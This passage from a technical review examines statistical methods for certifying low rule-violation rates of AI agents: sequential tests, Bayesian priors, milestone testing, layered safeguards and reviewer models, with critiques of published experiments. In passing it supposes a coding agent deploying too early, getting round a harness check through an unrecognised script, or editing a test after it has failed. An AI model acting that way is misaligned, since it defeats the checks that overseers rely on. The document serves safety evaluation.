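Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, tested simulated robots on a grid and found that the choice of prior had only a minor effect on the time needed. But a record with few or no violations provides little information about how low the violation rate is, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that a tester who must supply a complete prior distribution will add assumptions that nobody can justify.

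Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for only a few beliefs and then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and is least favourable to the claim. Suppose the company can defend a single statement, that the agent's rate is at or below 0.5% with probability q. It wants to claim that the rate is at most 2%. After n clean runs, the worst prior puts all of q at 0.5%, the highest rate the statement allows, and all the rest just above 2%, where a bad agent is most likely to look clean. The posterior probability of the claim is then at least

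q · 0.995ⁿ / ( q · 0.995ⁿ + (1 − q) · 0.98ⁿ ).

For q = 80%, this reaches 95% after 103 clean runs. For q = 50% it takes 194, the same as Wald's test, because the worst prior then puts half its probability on each of the two rates that the SPRT compares. For q = 10% it takes 339, as in the last row of the table.

The method also shows how much the number of clean runs needed can depend on the shape of the prior. The prior in the second row of the table gives a 39% chance to rates of 0.5% or less, and it needed only 49 clean runs. A tester who could defend that 39% but not the rest of the prior's shape would need 223, which is 174 more.

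Suppose q is 80% and one of the runs breaks the rule. The worst prior now puts the 80% at the lowest violation rate the tester considers possible, because an agent that good would almost never have produced the violation. If that floor is 0.01%, the company needs 343 runs in total instead of 103. Without a floor, the worst prior puts the 80% at a rate of zero, which the violation rules out, and no number of further clean runs restores any confidence. Zhao and colleagues include a floor in their method, which they developed for self-driving cars, where some failures are inevitable.

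They expect q to come from evidence such as simulation and verifying simple safety subsystems. For the coding agent, such a subsystem could be a small program in the harness that refuses every deploy command until the tests have passed. A proof that the program is correct would justify a high q. However, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the system, and the real system may differ from that description. For instance, the agent might deploy through a script that the program doesn't recognise as a deploy command.

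Even with conservative Bayesian inference, showing that the rate is at most one in a million can still take hundreds of thousands of runs. If the company is already 90% sure that the rate is at most one in ten million, it needs about 830,000 clean runs to be 95% sure that the rate is at most one in a million. Without that prior belief, it would need less than four times as many. If it starts out 95% sure, it needs no runs, but then the conclusion rests entirely on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference seems most useful at moderate rates, where a defensible belief replaces about a hundred runs.

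### Testing the steps separately

The second way to reduce the number of runs is to use the agent's structure. Suppose an early deployment happens only if three things go wrong in order: the agent issues the command too soon, the check in the harness lets it through, and a second language model that reviews deployments approves it. If each step goes wrong at most 1% of the time, whatever happened before it, the probability that all three go wrong in a run is at most one in a million.

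The company can then test each step separately, starting from a prepared state in which the earlier steps have already gone wrong. If 100 tests of each step produce no failures, then at 95% confidence the three failure rates add up to at most about 3%. Their product is largest when each rate is 1%, so it is at most about one in a million. Establishing this bound takes 300 short tests instead of 3 million whole runs.

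In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) do this kind of calculation for tests of dangerous capabilities. The task is a chain of k milestones, and the tester starts the agent at each one several times. A "clean sheet" means that every attempt fails, which is the good outcome here. The paper examines what a clean sheet implies about an agent that later gets B attempts, each at a single milestone, to complete the whole chain.

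The chance of finishing depends on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose the agent has B attempts in total to pass k milestones, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row, and for small p its chance of finishing is about B·pᵏ. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only k successes in total, and the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which is far larger. Checkpoints partway through the chain give values in between.

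The main theorem gives the smallest number of failed attempts, on average, that can certify a completion probability of at most ε with error α when the agent never succeeds. If checkpoints divide the k milestones into a stretches, the number approaches

ln(1/α) · (Bᵃ / (a! · ε))^(1/k)

as completion becomes rare, provided that the agent is unlikely to finish any one stretch within its budget. A stretch so short that the agent would almost certainly finish it drops out of the formula and needs almost no tests. The best plan divides the tests equally among the milestones that remain.

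For four milestones, a million attempts, ε = 0.01% and α = 2.5%, the formula gives very different requirements:

| What a failure erases | Failed attempts the tester needs |
|---|---|
| All progress | about 1,200 |
| Progress since a checkpoint after milestone 2 | about 31,000 |
| Nothing | about 16 million |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure erases all progress, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 185 attempts. If failures erase nothing, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. An agent that saves its files and notes between attempts is closer to the second case, so a tester who assumed a full reset could considerably overstate its safety.

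### When the steps fail together

All these savings depend on multiplying the rates. This doesn't require full independence, but the limit on each step has to hold after every possible history, including anything the agent remembers, and not only on average. Suppose a hidden condition, such as an ambiguous instruction in the task, makes all three of the company's safeguards fail in 1% of runs, and none of them fails otherwise. Tested separately, each safeguard would fail 1% of the time, so multiplying the rates would give one in a million, although all three actually fail together in one run in a hundred.

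Butler and Finelli criticised the same calculation in aircraft software, where engineers hoped to run three separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. Without independence, engineers can infer very little from the separate rates about how often the versions fail together. Testing can't confirm independence either, because joint failures could be far more common than independence implies and still be too rare to show up in a feasible test.

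An experiment by Knight and Leveson supported the criticism. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, if two checkers are perfect on 99% of tasks and each misses half the violations on the other 1%, each fails 0.5% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025% of tasks, but both actually fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. A reviewing model built on the same language model as the agent could well have the same blind spots.

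The prepared states are another weakness, because an agent may behave differently in a state it reached by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that their tests don't check this, and they cite findings that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task. They also cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo about systems that fail only when every part fails. If the tester assumes nothing about how the failures are related, testing the parts of such a system separately gains nothing over testing the whole.

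A language model's token probabilities provide structural information that needs no such assumption. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful replies to a given prompt and add up their exact probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply. It can prove that a model is unacceptable but not that it is acceptable, because the search may have missed other harmful replies.

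### Contracts between layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose dividing an agent's safeguards into three layers. Each layer has a contract under which it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumption holds. Their example is a robot in a care home.

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
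|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan follows the request, the rules and ethical limits |
| Operational | The user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified |
| Functional | The operational layer's guarantee | No collisions or excessive force, and a safe response to any violation |

Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three layers hold is then the probability that the user layer holds, times the probability that the operational layer holds given that the user layer did, times the probability that the functional layer holds given that both did. The layers don't need to be independent, but the tester has to measure the operational layer on plans that passed the user layer, and the functional layer on cases that passed both, and repeat the measurements if the language model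 is replaced.

These layers guard against different dangers, so the system is unsafe if any one of them fails. In the deployment example, by contrast, all three safeguards had to fail. Even if the layers' failures aren't independent, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the three failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that this sum is no more than one in a million takes about 3 million tests of each layer with no failures. The contracts therefore don't reduce the number of tests, although testing a single layer may take fewer resources than a whole run. Shared causes of failure lower the risk here, whereas they raised it in the deployment example. If three layers each fail 1% of the time and always fail together, the system fails 1% of the time, but if they fail independently, it fails almost 3% of the time.

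One of the bounds in the proposal is wrong in this situation. It starts with the simple lower bound on safety, one minus the sum of the failure rates, and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. When the three layers always fail together, this gives 1 − 3% + 3% = 100%, but the system is safe only 99% of the time. Subtracting the probability that all three fail at once would make the formula exact. As printed, it is an upper bound on safety, so a tester who relied on it could certify a system that falls short of its target.

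Bensalem and colleagues list estimating these probabilities as an open problem, partly because each step of a trace depends on the steps before it. A run of 40 steps is therefore not 40 independent tests of a layer. The simplest remedy is to record one verdict per layer for each run. The samples are then independent if the runs are, but the 3/v arithmetic applies again to every layer.

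## How the stopping rules compare on simulated systems

Simulation makes it possible to measure how often a test gives the wrong answer, because the experimenter sets the true violation rate, repeats the test many times and counts the errors. This can't be done with a real agent, whose true rate is unknown. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) compared seven tests this way, including two that no model checker offered at the time.

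### What gives way near the threshold

A test that compares a rate with a threshold should rarely be wrong, always reach an answer and use few runs. No test manages all three when the true rate is very close to the threshold. Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore sort tests into three classes, according to what gives way:

| Risk near the threshold | Tests | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|
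| A wrong answer | SPRT, fixed sampling plan | The indifference region |
| No answer | Gaussian interval, Chernoff-Hoeffding interval, Chow-Robbins | How far from the threshold a rate must be for the test to reach an answer reliably |
| A very long test | Azuma, Darling-Robbins | A guess at the distance, which affects only the speed |

The interval tests give an answer only if the whole interval is on one side of the threshold. Chow-Robbins keeps sampling until its interval reaches the width the user specified, and the other two interval tests fix the number of runs in advance.

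The Azuma and Darling-Robbins tests compare the count after n runs with the count expected at the threshold, and stop when the difference exceeds a boundary that grows with n. The boundary must grow faster than √n, or chance alone would eventually push the difference past it, and more slowly than n, or the test might never stop when the real difference is small. Azuma uses a boundary of order n^(3/4), and Darling-Robbins uses one of order √(n log n).

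Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to know whether the violation rate is above or below 1.25%, and the true rate is 1.3%. The SPRT for 0.5% against 2% passes this agent about one time in three. An interval from 523 runs nearly always contains 1.25%, so it rarely gives an answer. The betting interval described earlier would almost certainly give the right answer, but it would need roughly 1.1 million runs, which would cost between $90,000 and $2.1 million.

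### A true rate far from the threshold

Reijsbergen and colleagues used a program that drew zeros and ones with a known probability and passed them to each test, so they needed no model of a system. They repeated every setting 1,000 times, with error limits of 5%, and gave each sequential test at most 60 seconds.

In the easiest case the threshold was 50%, the true rate was 60%, and the experimenters set every test for a distance of exactly ten percentage points:

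| Test | Average runs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 37 | 95.0% |
| Fixed sampling plan | 64 | 94.3% |
| Chow-Robbins | 247 | 94.8% |
| Gaussian interval | 258 | 95.3% |
| Azuma | 380 | 100% |
| Chernoff-Hoeffding interval | 600 | 99.3% |
| Darling-Robbins | 1,170 | 100% |

The SPRT needed a seventh as many runs as the Gaussian interval, partly because it can stop early. Stopping early reduced the number of runs by 42% compared with the fixed sampling plan, which has the same indifference region and took 64 runs. The remaining factor of four comes from the interval test's stricter guarantee. The sampling plan only has to distinguish 40% from 60%, because errors are allowed at any rate in between. The interval test must keep its errors to 5% at every rate, so it has to distinguish 50% from 60%, and halving the gap quadruples the number of runs required.

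The user doesn't know the distance between the true rate and the threshold, and may set it too small. With a setting of one percentage point instead of ten, the SPRT took 371 runs, the sampling plan 6,760 and the Gaussian interval about 26,300. When the true rate is far from the threshold, the SPRT's runs grow in inverse proportion to the setting, while the fixed tests' runs grow with its inverse square. (The paper's text gives an inverse square root for the Gaussian interval, but its figures follow the inverse square.) This is a strong practical argument for the SPRT, since too small a setting adds far fewer runs than it does with the fixed tests.

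The Azuma and Darling-Robbins tests need many runs here partly because they are old constructions. On the same problem, the betting interval would exclude 50% after about 280 runs if the observed rate stayed at 60%, and it doesn't require a guess at how far the true rate is from 50%. The table therefore overstates how many runs are needed by a test that is valid at every rate.

### A true rate close to the threshold

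In the hardest case the true rate was 50.1% and the threshold was still 50%. The middle columns show what happened when the user expected a distance of ten percentage points, and the last two what happened with the correct setting of 0.1 points:

| Test | Right | No answer | Runs | Right, correct setting | Runs, correct setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 48% | 0% | 68 | 94% | 312,000 |
| Fixed sampling plan | 48% | 0% | 64 | 96% | 676,000 |
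| Gaussian interval | 6% | 90% | 259 | 95% | 2.6 million |
| Chernoff-Hoeffding interval | 1% | 99% | 600 | 99% | 6.0 million |
| Azuma | 0% | 100% | 240 million | 100% | 3.8 million |
| Darling-Robbins | 100% | 0% | 27 million | 100% | 22 million |

With the wide indifference region, the SPRT was right only about half the time. Narrowing the region to one percentage point on either side helped little, as the test was still right only 54% of the time after about 5,400 runs. The user can't see this problem in the output, because a pass looks the same as it would in an easy case. The Gaussian interval was wrong about 5% of the time, which is its error limit, and otherwise gave no answer, so the user at least knew that the test had not reached a conclusion.

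The Azuma test depends heavily on the guess. With a guess of ten points, it made 240 million draws in its 60 seconds without reaching an answer. Darling-Robbins took between 22 and 27 million draws regardless of the guess. A computer can make that many draws in seconds, but 27 million agent runs would cost at least $2.2 million. The betting interval would need about 5.3 million runs, which is fewer but still too expensive.

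A middle case, with a threshold of 20% and a true rate of 21%, is closer to the decisions companies face. With the correct setting of one percentage point, the SPRT was right 95% of the time after 2,140 runs on average, compared with 17,100 for the Gaussian interval and 170,000 for Darling-Robbins. With a setting of ten points, the SPRT stopped after 34 runs and was right 66% of the time.

These thresholds are all far higher than a safety rule would use, which makes tests based on a Gaussian approximation look more accurate than they would be in practice. At a threshold of 2%, the Gaussian interval formula needs 133 runs without a violation to conclude that the true rate is lower. An agent that breaks the rule in exactly 2% of runs would get through 133 runs without a violation 6.8% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

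### Intervals that miss too often

Budde and colleagues count the textbook, Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals as unsound, because the coverage of each falls below the stated level at some true rates. Many common intervals reach that level only on average over all rates from 0 to 1, which doesn't help a company whose agent has one particular rate. The Wilson interval with a continuity correction comes close, but its coverage still falls slightly short at high confidence levels when the rate is near 0 or 1.

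For yes-or-no verdicts, anyone can calculate the coverage exactly. Take every possible number of violations, work out the interval it would produce, and add up the probabilities of the numbers whose interval contains the true rate. The results for 149 runs and 95% intervals show how much depends on the rate:

- The textbook interval contains a true rate of 0.5% only 53% of the time, because it shrinks to 0% ± 0% whenever a sample has no violations.
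- The Wilson interval contains 0.5% about 96% of the time but contains 0.1% only 86% of the time.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval reaches at least 95% at both rates.

The same weakness affects averages, such as the average damage per run. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, a run has a large value about once in a thousand times and a value of zero otherwise. The usual 95% interval for the average, computed from 500 runs, contained the true average only 39% of the time. Most samples of 500 runs miss the rare large value, so the interval usually doesn't account for the damage that matters most.

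They also tested intervals for averages on 44 cases from a standard set of simulated systems, with 5,000 repetitions of 1,000 runs each. Coverage of the usual 95% interval was clearly too low in 10 cases, but the shortfalls were moderate, and the worst coverage was 90.8%. The results were worse when the program kept adding runs until the interval was narrow. Coverage was then clearly too low in 16 cases, and the worst was 72.3%.

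### Waiting for a narrow interval

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough can favour the agent, even though the tester checks only for precision and not for a favourable result. The interval's width depends on the observed violation rate. When violations are rare, a sample with fewer of them than expected produces a narrower interval, so the test tends to stop when the observed rate is below the true one.

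This happens even with the Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose the company samples until its 95% interval is at most 1.5 percentage points wide. The test stops at run 245 with no violations, at run 368 with one, and at run 463 with two. The upper end of the interval is below 1.56% in all three cases. An agent whose true rate is 1.56% stops at one of these points 4.4% of the time, and then looks safer than it is. If the sample size were fixed in advance, the upper end would fall below the true rate at most 2.5% of the time.

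*A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* finds this mistake in earlier work by Franzén, who built fixed-sample intervals from the SPRT and assumed that the interval at the stopping point kept its confidence level. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes a related problem with rules that use an estimated variance. If the estimate happens to be low early on, sampling stops too soon, so coverage is too low in small samples.

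*A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) offers one remedy, which is to adjust the whole procedure by computer until its overall coverage is right. Budde and colleagues note that a similar correction by Frey, which gives each interval a stricter confidence level, becomes very hard to compute beyond 100 to 1,000 runs. They recommend fixing the number of runs beforehand at the Clopper-Pearson worst case, about 17,200 for the width in the example.

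A sequential method by Chen avoids the worst case and needs fewer runs when the rate is near 0 or 1, as it is for safety rules. It kept its coverage in every calculation by Budde and colleagues, but nobody has proved that it always does.

The problem is common in the software that Budde and colleagues surveyed. Ten of the tools let the user ask for an interval of a given width around a probability. By default, six of them keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough, two use Chen's method, and only two use a method with proven coverage, the Okamoto bound, which takes more samples than necessary. The survey covers only the default settings for estimation. Several of the tools also offer the SPRT, which Budde and colleagues regard as sound outside its indifference region. They have since changed the default in their own tool, MODES. *PyDSMC* (2025), a Python tool for testing neural agents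 in simulated environments, selects the interval method automatically, so its users depend on that selection being sound.

### Systems that also involve choices

In a Markov decision process, a controller picks an action in each state and chance determines the next state. The tester wants the probability of reaching a goal under the best possible choices, but doesn't know the transition probabilities. The usual procedure is to sample paths, compute an interval for each transition probability, use these to derive an interval for the probability of reaching the goal, and repeat until that last interval is narrow enough.

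Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier correctness proofs for this procedure let every round use the entire permitted error. The proofs assume that only the final round matters, since the procedure discards the earlier answers. But the procedure stops when an interval looks precise enough, so the final round's chance of error isn't the same as that of a round chosen in advance. This flaw may not have led to wrong results, because the existing programs use Hoeffding's bound, which is so loose that Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the programs reliably fail.

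The exception was a 2019 method by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, which halves the permitted error from one round to the next. Its published code contained a bug in exactly this step, so Kueffner and colleagues rewrote it and used the corrected version as their baseline. They compared 20 methods on standard benchmark models, averaging ten repetitions for each. A method's score is the number of samples it needed relative to the best method for the same model, averaged geometrically over the models. These are some of the scores:

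| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| New test that bounds the final value directly | 1.3 |
| Betting, starting from a uniform prior | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson, updated after every sample | 2.1 |
| Clopper-Pearson, in rounds, error shrinking as 1/i² | 5.9 |
| Hoeffding, in rounds, error shrinking as 1/i² | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding, in rounds, error halving each time | 22 |
| Corrected 2019 method | 50 |

The headline 50-fold saving comes from comparing the corrected 2019 method with whichever method did best on each model, which a user can't know beforehand. The new test alone gives a saving of about 38-fold over the corrected 2019 method. The scores count a method that ran out of time on a model as needing twice as many samples as the worst method on that model, so they depend partly on this convention.

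Much of the gap also has little to do with confidence sequences. The 2019 method starts with rounds a thousand times larger than those of the otherwise similar method that scored 22, and it chooses actions differently. When rounds double in size, halving the permitted error each round instead of using the gentler 1/i² schedule accounts for another factor of three, because halving soon leaves almost none of the error for later rounds. The new test still saves a factor of about 4.5 against the best of the older-style methods. This comparison is the fairest measure of what the new statistics and the continuous updating add.

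The new method can't be applied directly to a coding agent, because the tester must observe the complete state and know which states can follow it. The betting result is more useful here. The betting method uses the same formula as the betting interval for a single violation rate, and it came within about 15% of the best score while remaining valid after every sample.

### Choosing which risk to take

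Reijsbergen and colleagues recommend no single test. They write on their companion website, *Hypothesis testing for statistical model checking*, that the choice depends on the problem and on how correct the answer has to be. However, the evidence rules out both waiting for a narrow fixed-sample interval and using Hoeffding's bound where an exact binomial calculation is possible.

Among the remaining tests, the SPRT needs the fewest runs when a company does not care where the true rate falls between its two chosen rates. Its coin-toss result at 50.1% is not a defect in that case, because the user had declared that differences between 40% and 60% did not matter. The risk is that a company widens this region to save money. If it raised the unacceptable rate from 2% to 4%, Wald's formula predicts that the average test of an agent that breaks the rule in 0.5% of runs would fall from about 324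 runs to 105. But an agent that breaks the rule in 2% of runs would then pass about 42% of the time.

A company that can't justify any indifference region can use the betting interval with a single threshold. At a threshold of 1.25%, this takes roughly 3,000 runs for an agent at 0.5%, about nine times as many as the SPRT. Capping the number of runs prevents a very long test, but the result may then be "undecided".

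## What sequential tests have saved in experiments on agents

Early stopping should matter more when each run takes money or hours of work than when a computer only has to generate random zeros and ones. Several papers since 2025 report using 78% fewer runs to test language-model agents, up to 70% fewer to test robots, and 74 times fewer hands to test poker-playing agents. These experiments tested task success or skill, and none tested a safety rule. A good part of each saving also comes from something other than early stopping.

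### Language-model agents that never failed

*AgentAssay* tests whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. The experiments covered five language models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code). They took 7,605 runs and cost $227 in total.

In the paper's worked example, an agent should succeed in at least 90% of runs, and a success rate of 80% or less counts as a regression. The tester accepts a 5% chance of failing an agent at 90% and a 10% chance of passing one at 80%. Under the SPRT, each failed run adds 0.693 to the log ratio and each success subtracts 0.118. The agent passes if the log ratio falls to −2.251 and fails if it rises to +2.890.

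The paper gives an average of 52 runs for an agent at 90% and 34 for one at 80%, while Wald's formula gives 54.4 and 53.5. The first difference is trivial, but the second reduces the saving at 80% from 69% to 51%, measured against the paper's fixed plan of 109 runs. That baseline is sound because the smallest exact plan for these limits is 109 runs with at most 16 failures, although the sample-size formula the paper cites for it gives 190. By Wald's formula, the SPRT roughly halves the number of runs at both rates.

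The main experiment reported a larger saving, against a fixed plan of 100 runs:

| Method | New runs per check | Cost per check | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| SPRT | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| SPRT with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Everything, including stored traces | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The SPRT took exactly 22 runs in each of the 250 checks, because every agent succeeded in every run. The 78% saving is therefore the saving for an agent that never fails. With the limits of the worked example, such an agent passes at run 20. An agent with a 90% success rate would save about half the runs, and one near 85.5%, where the test is slowest, would need about 80 runs by Wald's approximation.

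Since no success rate fell, the experiment can't show how often the SPRT misses a regression. It can't show much about false alarms either, because a flawless agent never comes close to failing. The 250 fixed-number checks alone would have needed 25,000 fresh runs, more than three times the reported total, so the checks must have shared runs.

The runs were also short. In the first phase of the experiments, they averaged between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model, and cost less than half a cent each, so the SPRT saved 22 cents per check. *AgentAssay* prices complex runs at $5 to $15. At $10 per run, going from 109 runs to 54 would save about $550 per scenario.

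A test suite that fails if any scenario fails needs a stricter limit on each scenario's error rate than a single scenario tested alone. With a 5% false-fail rate in each of 50 independent scenarios, a good agent would fail the suite 92% of the time. *AgentAssay* corrects for this with the standard Holm-Bonferroni method. But its procedure for deciding whether to deploy stops sampling with the SPRT and then takes the verdict from Fisher's exact test or a z-test, which is a problem because their p-values assume that the number of runs was fixed in advance.

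### Old traces and new versions

Fingerprints and stored traces are separate from the SPRT. A fingerprint condenses a trace into 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what they cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent. The 86% detection rate is hard to interpret because the experiment included no deliberately damaged agent, so nobody can tell a detection from a false alarm. A real change in cost or length may also be harmless.

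The "100% cost savings" in *AgentAssay* come from using stored traces, which requires no new runs. But *AgentAssay* acknowledges that stored traces can't show whether a new version has become worse, because it has no traces yet. Traces of the old version can serve as the baseline, so only the new version needs fresh runs.

Stored traces are more useful when the agent stays the same and the rules change. If the company with the coding agent adds a rule that the agent must never edit a test after it has failed, the company can check its stored traces without running the agent again.

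*AgentAssay* also proposes a "warm start", in which the SPRT begins from the log ratio from an earlier version's results. This treats the old runs as if the new version had done them. The paper acknowledges that a misleading start weakens the error guarantee, but calls the damage small for up to 20 old runs. In the worked example, 20 flawless old runs put the log ratio at −2.36, which is past the limit for a pass, so the new version would pass without being run.

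### Comparing two robots

Robot experiments are slow because a person usually has to reset the scene after every run. Researchers typically manage 10 to 60 runs per policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sequential test of whether a new policy succeeds more often than an old one. The SPRT doesn't directly apply here because it compares two specified success rates, and both are unknown.

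Their test, STEP, has a maximum number of runs per policy and a stopping rule that a computer works out beforehand. For each n, the computer chooses which pairs of success counts, after n runs of each policy, will stop the test and declare the new policy better. It chooses as many pairs as it can while keeping the chance of a false claim within a limit. With a 5% limit and a maximum of 500 runs, the total chance allowed so far rises by 0.01 percentage points with each run. The limit has to hold whatever success rate two equally good policies share, so the computer checks it on a grid of shared rates. The mirror-image pairs stop the test and declare the new policy worse. If the test reaches the maximum without hitting a pair in either set, the result is undecided.

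In one hardware experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel successfully in 56% of 50 runs with an early version of its policy and in 92% after further training. To tell the two versions apart, STEP needed 19 runs of each when the maximum was 50 and 23 when it was 500. In another experiment, a single policy wiped up a spill in 80% of runs with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP needed between 8 and 13 runs in each condition.

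Smaller gaps were much harder to detect. In two comparisons on a task where a robot puts a carrot on a plate, the success rates differed by 8 and 9 percentage points, and the tests reached no decision after 100 runs on each side. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the maximum would need to be about 500. They applied the tests to runs they had already done, so the savings are hypothetical.

They also compared two policies on three simulated tasks, with a 1% limit on false claims and a maximum of 500 runs per policy and task. The last column below is a rough calculation of the fixed number of runs per policy that a tester would have needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, given the observed rates:

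| Task | Success rates | Runs with STEP | Fixed plan for these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8% and 39% | 36 | about 45 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 131 | about 235 |
| Stacking cubes | 0% and 3% | 225 | about 420 |
| Total | | 392 | about 700 |

Compared with 500 runs for every task, STEP saved 74%, mostly because it didn't have to prepare for the hardest comparison every time. A tester who knew the rates beforehand could have fixed the total at about 700 runs, and STEP would then have saved about 44%. Testers don't know the rates in advance, though, so the 74% saving is real too. Each figure comes from a single sequence of runs, and another sequence could have stopped much earlier or later. The paper's headline figure of 32% compares STEP with an older sequential test, which took 578 runs.

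Cube stacking is the most like a safety rule of these tasks, because it depends on a rare event. A company would face the same difficulty in checking whether a new coding agent breaks its rule less often than the old one. If the true rates are 0.5% and 2%, a fixed-size comparison with 5% error rates takes about 1,180 runs of each version. The total of about 2,360 runs is 4.5 times the 523 needed to test one version against those two rates. A company that can state acceptable and unacceptable rates should probably test the new agent against them instead of comparing it with the old one.

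### Partial credit

When a test records only success or failure, a robot that completes 90% of a task counts as a failure, just like one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no result with a progress score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed.

Their test, N-SCORE, is a bet of the kind described earlier. The tester starts with $1 and, after one run of each policy, multiplies the wealth by

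1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score, and the stake ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier runs. If the new policy is no better on average, the bet is at best fair, so the wealth reaches $20 with a probability of at most 5%. The theorem in the paper states this as the chance that the new policy is no better, given that the test favoured it. That doesn't follow, and Younes and Simmons made the same slip.

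Snyder and colleagues tried the tests on stored runs from an earlier robot study, with five tasks in simulation and five on hardware. The table gives total runs of both policies, counting an undecided task at its maximum:

| Setting | Maximum | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, progress | Older betting test, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 | 604 |
| Hardware | 500 | 376 | 286 | 260 |

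Here almost all of the improvement over STEP comes from the scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's older betting test does about as well as N-SCORE in simulation and slightly better on hardware. N-SCORE did better when comparing two reinforcement-learning algorithms on seven simulated control tasks, taking 894 runs instead of 1,758, but 95% of that difference came from one task, balancing a pendulum.

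Progress scores also measure something different from success rates. On two of the hardware tasks, progress scores distinguished the policies but success rates didn't. A policy with a higher average score may still complete the whole task less often. A company could score near misses in the same way, for example by giving partial marks against a coding agent that tried to deploy too early and was blocked. This might quickly reveal that a new version is more careless, but a low average score wouldn't show that the violation rate is below 2%, because that rate counts only actual violations.

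### Taking the luck out of poker

Poker results are mostly luck over short periods, so matches have to be long. In 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against professionals over 20 days, a number the organisers had fixed beforehand. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) analysed 71,439 hands of two-player Texas hold'em played by 15 configurations of language-model agents. The agents cost between $0.07 and $0.30 per hand to run. The aim was to estimate each agent's average winnings per hand, not to pass or fail it. Sampling stopped when a 95% confidence sequence extended no more than one big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) to each side of the estimate.

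Before computing the interval, they corrected each hand for luck with an existing method called AIVAT. Suppose an agent's position is estimated to be worth 2 big blinds on average before a card is dealt and 10 after. AIVAT subtracts 8 from the agent's result for that hand. It makes such corrections wherever the probabilities are known, which includes the cards and the agent's own random choices but not the opponent's. The corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't bias the result, and good estimates make it much less noisy.

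The correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54 and the number of hands by a median factor of 74. Both sides of the comparison used the same stopping rule, so the 74-fold reduction comes from the correction and includes no saving from early stopping. It exceeds 54 mainly because noisier results require longer series, and over a longer series a confidence sequence must be slightly wider relative to the standard error to keep its guarantee.

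The 74-fold figure also depends on an interval whose coverage is only approximately right, with the approximation improving as the sample grows. With an exact interval, the median factor was 1.37. The exact interval extends at least

4B ln(2/α) / t

to each side after t hands, however small the variance, where B is a bound on the largest corrected win or loss. If B were 200 big blinds, reaching a margin of one big blind would take at least 2,951 hands. Li and colleagues proved a suitable bound only for Leduc hold'em, a much smaller game, so even the 1.37 comes without a certified guarantee.

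In principle the company could correct its coding agent's verdicts in the same way. Whoever runs the language model can know its token probabilities, but the company would still need a model that predicts at each step how likely the run is to end in a violation. Even then, the same exact interval would remain too wide. If the corrections removed all the variance, reaching a margin of 0.75 percentage points, enough to separate 0.5% from 2%, would still take at least 984 runs, compared with 523 for the fixed plan.

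### When runs take minutes or hours

Simulated environments of the kind PyDSMC is designed for usually run quickly, so a few hundred extra runs don't matter much. They matter more when a simulation includes a language model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* modified a well-known model of segregation, in which about 320 simulated people on a grid move house if fewer than 70% of their neighbours belong to their own group. In the modified version, a language model classified one person's neighbours.

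The researchers compared the share of satisfied people in the two versions over time, and the statistical model checker MultiVeStA set the number of simulations according to the precision they requested. They found no difference, but one person is about 0.3% of the population and the intervals could be ten percentage points wide, so the comparison could hardly have detected a difference. The experiment tested neither safety nor task success, and it is useful here mainly as a measurement of time.

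Each simulation with the language model took about seven and a half minutes. If the coding agent's runs took that long, an SPRT that waits for each result before starting the next run would take 42 hours on average to test a good agent. The fixed plan, run on a hundred machines at once, would finish in about 45 minutes.

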